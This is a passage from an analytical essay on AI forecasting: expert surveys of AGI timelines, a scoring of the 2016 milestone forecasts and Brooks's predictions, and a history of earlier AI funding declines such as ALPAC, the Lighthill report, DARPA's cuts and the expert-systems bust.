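The analysis adds uncertainty of its own. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance in 10 years, 50 percent in 40 and 90 percent in 100. The team fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's points and averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

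$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F$ reaches one half, which may not match any respondent's own estimate. Suppose Ann thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 10 years and a 90 percent chance within 20, while Bob thinks it has a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 100. Their average curve reaches one half at 20 years, although the midpoint between their own 50 percent dates is 55 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. In the 2016 data, the median respondent's own date for full automation was 100 years away, compared with 122 years for the averaged curves.

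The survey therefore supports the claim that most researchers did not expect human-level machines within a decade or two, but not the stronger claim that 2061 was the field's considered estimate. Changes in forecasts over time are more informative than any single date, as long as the question stays the same.

### Ford's interviews and some early dates

The technology writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Hassabis and Hinton, for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each of them by what year AGI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average answer was 2099.

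Only two let Ford publish their names with their dates. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks said 2200. The anonymous answers ranged from 2036 to 2188, and four of the 18 dates, including Kurzweil's, were 2040 or earlier.

Thirteen of the dates were a whole number of decades from 2018, including three answers of 2068 (50 years) and three of 2118 (100 years). These were presumably rough estimates, so their average of 2099 looks more precise than it is. Still, the leaders Ford spoke to were, if anything, more cautious than the researchers in Grace's survey.

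Shane Legg, who started DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, was much bolder than the company's public tone suggested. He wrote in a blog post at the end of 2011 that his probability distribution for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave it about even odds by 2028.

Others later came to expect AGI soon. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites Hinton's 2023 statement that he had suddenly changed his mind and now expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2024 that AGI was about five years away.

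### How the dates moved

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times, most recently in December 2024. It published its report on that latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
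| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2022 figure for HLMI used here; later publications give 2060. Either way, the date had hardly moved in six years, although GPT-3 and much of the growth in training compute came in that time. It moved 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. The timing suggests that talking to a capable language model changed more researchers' minds than superhuman chess had.

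Some of the change may come from differences in who was surveyed. The 2016 team invited authors from two conferences, whereas the last two rounds drew on six conferences and journals. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press article, only 10 percent of those invited to the latest round replied. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner, the true average is earlier than 2042. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

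In a separate survey from about the same time, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* put the sample at 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents were asked about the route to AGI rather than the date, so the result is compatible with early AGI if new approaches come quickly.

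The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives later dates than the AI Impacts series. The institute surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent.

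The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, at a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, in effect a return to METR's slower, longer-run trend.

Researchers in a smaller survey, by the publication Cybernews, gave far earlier dates. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent of 103 researchers said in October 2026 that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That requires much less than doing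 every task, so someone impressed by current models could reasonably say that they qualify. Yet 52.4 percent of the researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The 22.3 percent represents 23 of 103 respondents. Even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), from 7 November, probably describes the same survey. Its main figure, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, measures researchers' preferences rather than their forecasts.

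The boldest forecasts of that autumn came from people who study AI risk. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. The main new evidence came from METR, which found that Anthropic's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones describes these forecasters as a small circle, and most of them still expect the gravest dangers in a few years rather than months.

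### Scoring the 2016 milestones

None of the dates that surveys forecast for HLMI has arrived yet. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, by 2026. The table covers ten of the 32.

| Milestone | Forecast (even odds) | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | 2019 | Not by the forecast date |
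| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, in a shorter format |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Nearly, in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by the forecast date |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by the forecast date |
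| Outplay professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on the standard 57 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | In part, by 2026 |

A forecast of even odds by 2024 means that a milestone is thought as likely to arrive by 2024 as not. If the respondents were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would arrive before their forecast dates and half after. An early arrival is not a mistake by itself, but an error of 25 years on a 34-year forecast is hard to explain by chance.

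Several of the entries require judgement about whether the milestone was met. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player poker, but that is a different test from surviving a tournament with thousands of entrants. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of StarCraft II players, but it was not shown to be able to win half its games against the very best. For the essay-writing entry, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top mark in Advanced Placement US History, a high-school exam that includes essay questions.

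The coding milestone is the hardest to score. Respondents had to imagine a system that could write sorting code given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of the sorting method at work. OpenAI's Codex could write such programs in 2021, but its training data probably contained many copies of them. It met the milestone's practical purpose, though perhaps not in the way intended.

### Mathematics, language and code

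The respondents' largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have had some indirect help. But AI systems also earned gold-medal scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new. AI systems have since settled some open problems, which counts towards the 2059 milestone, but the milestone also requires them to choose the theorems themselves, which they do not yet do routinely.

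Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress in mathematics long after 2016. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that usually take specialists hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent in OpenAI's own testing in December 2024, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025.

Models also improved very quickly at coding. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year. Some of the rise may be spurious, because OpenAI found in a February 2026 audit that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

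These errors are correlated. The 2016 respondents answered a year before the transformer appeared, and the language models built on it produced the essay, the code and much of the mathematics. Anyone who failed to foresee that development would have predicted all three too late. The errors are therefore better evidence that researchers missed one large advance than that they are too pessimistic in general.

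Progress has also been uneven within a single model. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) records an Olympiad gold medal, but also notes that the top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time. Few people in 2016 would have predicted that AI would win the medal before it could read clocks reliably.

### Cars, robots and Brooks's scorecard

Predictions about machines in the physical world, by contrast, tended to be too optimistic. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In November 2017, General Motors told investors that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019. Neither company met its target. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024.

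Brooks wanted to hold people accountable for such claims, including himself. On 1 January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions*, with forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He gave each forecast a "no earlier than" or "by" date, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. With scorecards up to January 2026, his list is one of the most carefully documented forecasts of the period.

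| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | No earlier than 2021 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 |
| The same with free choice of stops, within a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo, San Francisco, 2024, with remote help |
| Popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Disputable |
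| An agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, by Brooks's count |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks was right about the first taxi service and that the car makers were far too optimistic, but he overcorrected. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, about eight years before his earliest date for one like it. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. That matters for the service's cost and for what the cars can do alone, but passengers were already riding with nobody at the wheel.

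He graded his deep learning predictions generously. He counted the press prediction as fulfilled because some outlets wrote that the technology had been oversold, which is a weaker claim than that its era was over. He also accepted large language models as the "next big thing". They did become one in 2023, but they can hardly be what comes after deep learning, since they are a form of it.

The wording of his predictions also favours a sceptic. "No earlier than 2048" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so a forecaster who names distant enough dates will be right for decades. Brooks took more risk when he wrote "by", as he did with robot hands. In January 2026 he repeated that prediction in a stronger form, saying that the dexterity of robots in actual use would still be poor compared with human hands in 2036.

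The evidence from robots has so far supported him more than the evidence from taxis. The forecast dates for the laundry and LEGO milestones passed without robots reaching them, although researchers had expected both long before a computer could match the best Putnam entrants. Part of the reason is probably that robots have less material to learn from. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, proofs and code, and a program can check many answers in those fields automatically. Nobody had a comparable record of how fingers handle cloth, and a robot can practise on real shirts only in real time.

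### What earlier AI predictions were worth

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the longer record in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), using a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and both were similar to the dates in older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction.

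That interval is suspiciously convenient because it is short enough to make a prediction interesting and long enough that few people will hold the predictor to it. A forecaster who gives such a date, like the "fifty years" that Yudkowsky distrusted, may be expressing a feeling about the future rather than knowledge of machines.

Most of the cautious researchers of 2016–2018 did not fit this pattern, because they named dates much further away. The latest AI Impacts respondents gave a date of 2042, which does fit, since it was about 18 years away when they answered in December 2024. The forecast date has not simply receded as time passed. If researchers had still put HLMI 45 years away, as they did in 2016, their answer in 2024 would have been 2069.

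Researchers moved the date closer because they had seen language models do things that most of them had expected much later. Forecasters should respond to evidence this way, but they may still have moved the date too little or too far. The answer shifted by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were little more than a year apart, so researchers can hardly have known the date with much confidence at either time.

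## How earlier AI funding declines happened

In the usual history of the field, failed predictions have cost AI researchers more than their reputations. They also cost them much of their funding, once in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Each decline is supposed to have followed the same course:

1. Researchers promise a great deal.
2. A funder, usually a government, pays for the work because of those promises.
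3. The results fall short.
4. An official review points this out.
5. The funder withdraws the money.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford in the 1970s, told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised too much to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He said they felt their next proposal could not promise less than the last one, so they promised more.

The order of events alone cannot show that this account is right. When funding falls soon after a disappointment, the reason may be that Congress changed the law or a cheaper product became available, and the researchers who lose their grants may not be able to tell which cause was responsible.

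### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and the organisers had chosen the 49 sentences it translated in advance. Newspapers wrote about a "robot brain". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years. The US government badly wanted to read Soviet science, and by the mid-1960s it had spent about $20 million on machine translation.

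The programs could not cope with ambiguity. Bar-Hillel, the logician Dreyfus credited for his "first step" objection, gave the example "the box was in the pen". A reader knows the pen is a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings but does not help a program choose between them.

In 1964 the government's worries led to a review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the committee, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). It concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for machine translation soon dried up.

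This case fits the standard account best, but the committee's argument was partly economic. It found that the government had no shortage of human translators. If translators had been scarce, even a poor machine might have been worth paying for. The committee also recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science. Machine translation remained in use, and the US Air Force began running a system called Systran in 1970.

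The field was also easy to shut down because so few agencies funded it. Haigh considers this a general weakness of early AI, which needed expensive computers and had little to sell, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

### The Lighthill report

The best-known review of AI is the one James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, wrote in 1972. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, requested it, as McCarthy explains in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, though some accounts wrongly say that Parliament did. The council was the main funder of university science in Britain, and it wanted help deciding on the growing number of applications for AI research.

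Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered practical work such as reading printed text or working out the structure of chemicals.
- Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system.
- Category B was the "bridge" between the two. Lighthill also called it "building robots", and it included programs that played games or stacked blocks on an imaginary table.

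He thought that categories A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He found category B much more disappointing. This mattered for funding because, without B as a bridge between A and C, he saw no single field of AI to support. Work in A could go to computer science and control engineering, and work in C to biology and psychology.

His main technical criticism concerned the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has to consider $b$ possibilities at each of $d$ steps, the number of combinations is

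$$b^d$$

With ten possibilities per step, six steps give a million combinations and twelve steps give a trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further. Lighthill argued that programs could handle this growth only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem. Chess programs, for example, evaluated positions with a formula that human experts had designed. He rated the best of them at the level of an experienced amateur and said that people supplied the intelligence, while the computer supplied speed and reliability. AlphaZero later learned to evaluate positions without such a formula.

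Lighthill took inflated promises into account. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such claims with how earlier predictions had turned out. His own view, that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", held up well for the rest of the century. He was less accurate about the recognition of handwritten characters, which he thought was completely out of reach.

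Four other researchers replied in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the collection in which the council published Lighthill's survey. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh objected to one thing, that Lighthill valued work on the brain's hardware more than work on its software. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's best-known AI group, complained well into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. The last complaint is only partly fair, because Lighthill's list of contacts included Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and Terry Winograd, all leading figures in American AI.

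### Agar's rereading of Lighthill

In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered the review from the start. The standard account instead treats the review as an independent verdict that then caused the cut. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) summarises Agar's finding as "quite a strong steer" about the expected conclusions. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

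A council may tell a reviewer about its doubts without having decided the result. But if the doubts came first, the report can't have been their original cause, and some of its influence came from confirming what the council already suspected.

Agar also explains that Lighthill was likely to reach this conclusion because he had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. A program that stacked imaginary blocks did not meet that standard, even if it worked perfectly. Different promises from Michie might not have persuaded Lighthill, but they would have given him less to attack.

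*Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a published exchange about the history of British AI, defends the choice of an outsider as normal British practice and describes Lighthill as something of an "inside-outsider". He had about two months for the job. According to Agar, his expenses were estimated at £491.40, for 39 days of work at £12.60 a day.

Local politics mattered too. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, wrote that other Edinburgh departments resented the AI researchers for their publicity and for doing so much research while everyone else carried heavy teaching loads. Lighthill, who was not a neutral witness, claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. In the same year, two other reviewers recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that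 the department was worth supporting but under-resourced.

British AI research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, although some accounts imply that it disappeared. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, with the government's £350 million Alvey programme for computing. It returned mainly because of fear of Japanese competition, even though nobody had refuted Lighthill's argument about category B.

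### DARPA's new conditions in the 1970s

Haigh cites a report that in the 1960s the US agency DARPA, then called ARPA, spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to deliver a particular product. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, funded it generously while at the agency, and later returned to its faculty.

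This arrangement ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried that the military had too much influence over university research. In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment required research funded by the Defense Department to relate directly to a military purpose. According to Haigh, the law that specifically restricted ARPA came in 1973. The new conditions applied to physics and mathematics as well as AI, and the National Science Foundation took on more responsibility for basic research.

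The Lighthill report and a DARPA study made it harder for AI researchers to meet the new conditions, since both suggested that most AI work would not be useful soon. But Congress had begun to restrict military research before Lighthill started writing his survey, which weakens the claim that he set off an international collapse. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory had such an effect.

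The speech-understanding programme fits the standard account better. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year effort to build systems that could understand connected speech, hoping for one that could take commands from a pilot. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the programme's stated goals, but its possible sentences were built in beforehand, so speakers had to keep to its permitted word orders. Carnegie Mellon and two other teams demonstrated their systems at the end of the programme in 1976. Many histories report that an angry DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but these later demonstrations suggest that the cut was less abrupt. DARPA did not immediately fund a successor on the same scale.

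Moravec thought the cut was a punishment for broken promises. He told Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year, to almost nothing. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA in the 1980s, had heard a different story from his colleagues. At the 1984 panel that McDermott and colleagues published, he said the speech programme had been cut for political reasons, because people in the agency wanted to fund new things, and that most of the AI programme had stayed intact. Both accounts are second-hand, since Moravec was outside the agency and Ohlander had not yet joined it when the cut was made.

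### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh goes further and argues that there was no first AI winter. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists.

| | SIGART members |
|---|---|
| 1969 | about 620 |
| 1973 | 1,241 |
| Mid-1978 | 3,500 |

Membership in SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, roughly doubled in the four years before Lighthill's report, growing about 19 percent a year. It grew faster over the next five years, during the supposed winter, at about 23 percent a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference had almost 1,000 registrants in 1977. References to "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose steadily through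 the 1970s, according to Google's Ngram viewer.

Haigh argues that so many people remember a winter because the cuts fell mostly on a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. A young lecturer starting an AI course at a smaller university in 1976 had no large DARPA contract to lose.

These figures don't measure research funding. A student could join SIGART for a modest fee, and authors may mention AI when writing about its failure. A laboratory can also lose funding while interest in its subject grows. Haigh's evidence therefore counts strongly against a fall in interest but is compatible with a fall in funding at the top. An AI winter usually means a fall in both, and by that definition the 1970s were not one.

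### The boom of the 1980s

Nobody seriously disputes the second decline, which began with much higher expectations. Companies had found an AI product they could use, the expert system. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules. A rule for a computer manufacturer might be "if the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller". The engineer then ran the program on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it, and asked the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's leading advocate, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

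The AI boom's most famous success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into complete lists of parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and its first release had 480 rules. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Other histories give $40 million over six years for XCON alone. Either saving was large for one program, but the gap shows how loosely people told its story.

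By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Two of the manufacturers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., came out of MIT.

Governments joined in because of competition from Japan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort costing over $400 million to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Haigh describes how Feigenbaum used the project to campaign for American spending, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with a programme called Alvey, and Europe with one called ESPRIT. DARPA launched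 the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade, according to *Strategic Computing*, the 2002 history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

DARPA sold the initiative to Congress with promises of military applications, including a vehicle that could drive itself across country. The plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning were ready for large-scale use and mostly needed faster computers. This was risky, since Lighthill had argued ten years earlier that faster computers would do little against the combinatorial explosion.

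### What the 1984 panel said about a winter

The panel on the "dark ages" of AI met in the middle of this boom. According to a popular account, the speakers described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Some accounts attribute the warning to Schank and Minsky, others to Schank and John McDermott.

The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published contains no such chain. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only when one speaker mentions meeting him at a different event. There were two McDermotts, which probably explains some of the confusion. Drew McDermott chaired the session and described the worst case. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed expectations would lead to any loss of research funding.

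Schank warned that big business could cause a backlash, and he thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant" to it. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book or two on the subject. He expected that when those groups failed to deliver, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above DARPA, and those officials could cut off research funding.

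John McDermott replied by listing the false expectations people might have. They might overestimate what AI programs could do, think anyone could build one after a day's training, expect every project to succeed, or assume a finished system would never make mistakes. In each case, he thought, a disappointed customer would learn more about the technology and carry on, as long as some projects proved useful. He also found that most customers were cautious about what AI could do in their own work. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had the same impression of the general public.

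An audience member objected that the companies with the most money often trained their staff from a single book, and that they did have high expectations. Another, from a large corporation, said his company had started to avoid the terms "AI" and "expert systems", which he called "expectation management".

The other two speakers were fairly optimistic. Ohlander expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but also enough successes to sustain government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", a smaller and less fragile bubble that might be good for research.

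In 1984, when AI research had plenty of funding, Schank was also concerned that the boom was taking people away from science. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than it could find researchers to use, because companies were hiring them to develop products.

### How the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost most of its business within a year or so. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and they cost less. Workstation makers could spread the cost of a new processor over many kinds of customers, while Symbolics had to recover it from Lisp users alone.

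This part of the decline could have happened without any disappointment with AI, since even customers satisfied with their expert systems had reason to move them to cheaper machines. But demand for Lisp-based products must also have weakened. If hardware prices had been the only cause, companies selling Lisp software for the new workstations should have thrived. Lucid, one of these companies, did well for a few years but had failed by the mid-1990s.

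Expert systems could not learn, made absurd mistakes in unusual cases, and needed their rules updated whenever products or procedures changed. Digital Equipment, the industry's model customer, had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. Haigh points out that companies had bought the software to reduce their dependence on experts and then had to hire new ones to maintain it. AI specialists were scarce and expensive, so few companies could afford to hire them.

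Schank's warning about poorly trained corporate AI groups was largely accurate, but his prediction about what would happen next is harder to confirm. Companies may have stopped buying without complaining to anyone in Washington. In July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry, according to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas of doubtful practicality, produced impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies flourished, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. A technology could evidently survive an ambitious sales pitch if ordinary companies could make it work.

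DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had mixed results. Speech recognition progressed well, but the self-driving vehicle did not, and DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. Still, work the programme funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. Federal budget cuts under President Reagan also reduced the programme's ambitions. In 1987, Jack Schwartz became director of DARPA's computing office. He thought little of expert systems and wanted to spend the money on more promising technologies.

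Roland and Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that DARPA chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turn to high-performance computing, which uses very fast machines for numerical work. DARPA's leaders changed their priorities without a public verdict like ALPAC's and continued to fund computer research under another heading. Some of the AI work proved useful later. During the Gulf War of 1990–1991, the military planned transport with DART, a program DARPA had funded. DART's supporters claimed that the savings repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

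Japan's Fifth Generation project fits the standard account even less well. It produced working parallel computers, but not machines that could converse or reason as its planners had hoped. Ordinary computers had also improved so much that few customers wanted specialised ones. The government still funded the project for its full ten years, until 1992, and then paid for a short follow-up, whereas in Drew McDermott's worst case it would have left computing immediately.

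### Hendler's several causes

James Hendler, a computer scientist who had worked at DARPA, argued in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) that several causes combined to produce the AI funding decline of the 1980s. One was the arrival of cheaper computers that could run expert-system tools, such as NASA's CLIPS, without special hardware. Another was the research cuts of the 1970s. Because basic research takes years to produce usable technology, the cuts, in his view, left fewer new ideas a decade later for improving expert systems, whose weaknesses might otherwise have been fixed.

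Haigh's membership figures make this less convincing, since the number of people interested in AI grew quickly throughout the 1970s. They don't refute it, because the laboratories that lost money had done much of the ambitious research. Schank heard from DARPA about a surplus of money in 1984, which suggests that funding was no longer the bottleneck. But it takes years to train a researcher, so earlier cuts may have caused the shortage of people. Schank's own explanation, that companies were hiring people away from research, doesn't depend on earlier cuts.

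The AI decline that followed, which Haigh calls a two-decade slump, lasted much longer than anything in the 1970s. By 2010 books mentioned "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Counting mentions probably exaggerates the fall, because work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Drew McDermott's worst case had included such renaming, though he had thought the whole scenario unlikely.

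### How much hype explains

The following ratings are judgements about how different each decline would have been if researchers and companies had made more modest promises.

| Decline | Weight of hype | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | Large | Human translators were cheap and available |
| British AI, from 1973 | Moderate | The council's existing doubts, Lighthill's views on useful research, disputes at Edinburgh |
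| DARPA's AI funding, 1970s | Small to moderate | Vietnam-era law, new priorities |
| Lisp machines, from 1987 | Small | Cheaper general-purpose workstations |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Large | Maintenance costs, shortage of skilled staff |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | Moderate | Budget cuts, new leadership |

The Fifth Generation project is not in the table because it missed its goals without losing its funding early.

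Hype contributed most to the declines when funders had paid for a specific product and could compare it with what was promised. ALPAC could compare machine translations with human ones, and a company could add up what it paid people to maintain its expert system's rules. Hype contributed least when funding depended on something outside AI, such as a law about military research or the price of a workstation.

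Overpromising also can't explain why AI suffered when other technologies did not. Haigh notes that researchers in computer graphics and databases made overoptimistic predictions in the same decades, but their technologies eventually met or surpassed those predictions. AI researchers' approaches did not, and until the 1980s the field had few customers to keep it going in the meantime. If AI researchers had made the same promises but had more independent sources of money, one committee or agency would probably have found it harder to do so much damage.

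Inflated expectations explain much of the second decline's size. Fear of Japan and confidence in expert systems had brought in billions of dollars within a few years, so much more funding could be lost than in 1973. But the decline was not worldwide. Haigh points out that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American companies were closing their AI departments.

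## Why researchers stressed the distance to AGI, and why some now stress its nearness

Many of the people who spoke for AI in 2017 and 2018 were old enough to remember the decline of the late 1980s. They had watched companies close their AI departments, and some had worked on neural networks when few colleagues took them seriously. These experiences probably had some effect on how they talked in public. But a researcher could tell a reporter that AGI is far away for any of several reasons, and each would probably show up in other things the researcher says or does.

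| Reason for caution | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief that AGI is far off | The same estimate in private as in public |
| Fear of a winter | Complaints about other people's promises, especially from those who remember a crash |
| Protecting the field's scientific reputation | Distance from grand claims even when money is plentiful |
| Correcting the press | Objections to particular stories |
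| Resistance to talk of risk or regulation | Use of AGI's distance as an argument against worrying or making rules |

Sincere belief is compatible with all the rest, so evidence of another motive does not show that a researcher was insincere.

### Fear of another crash

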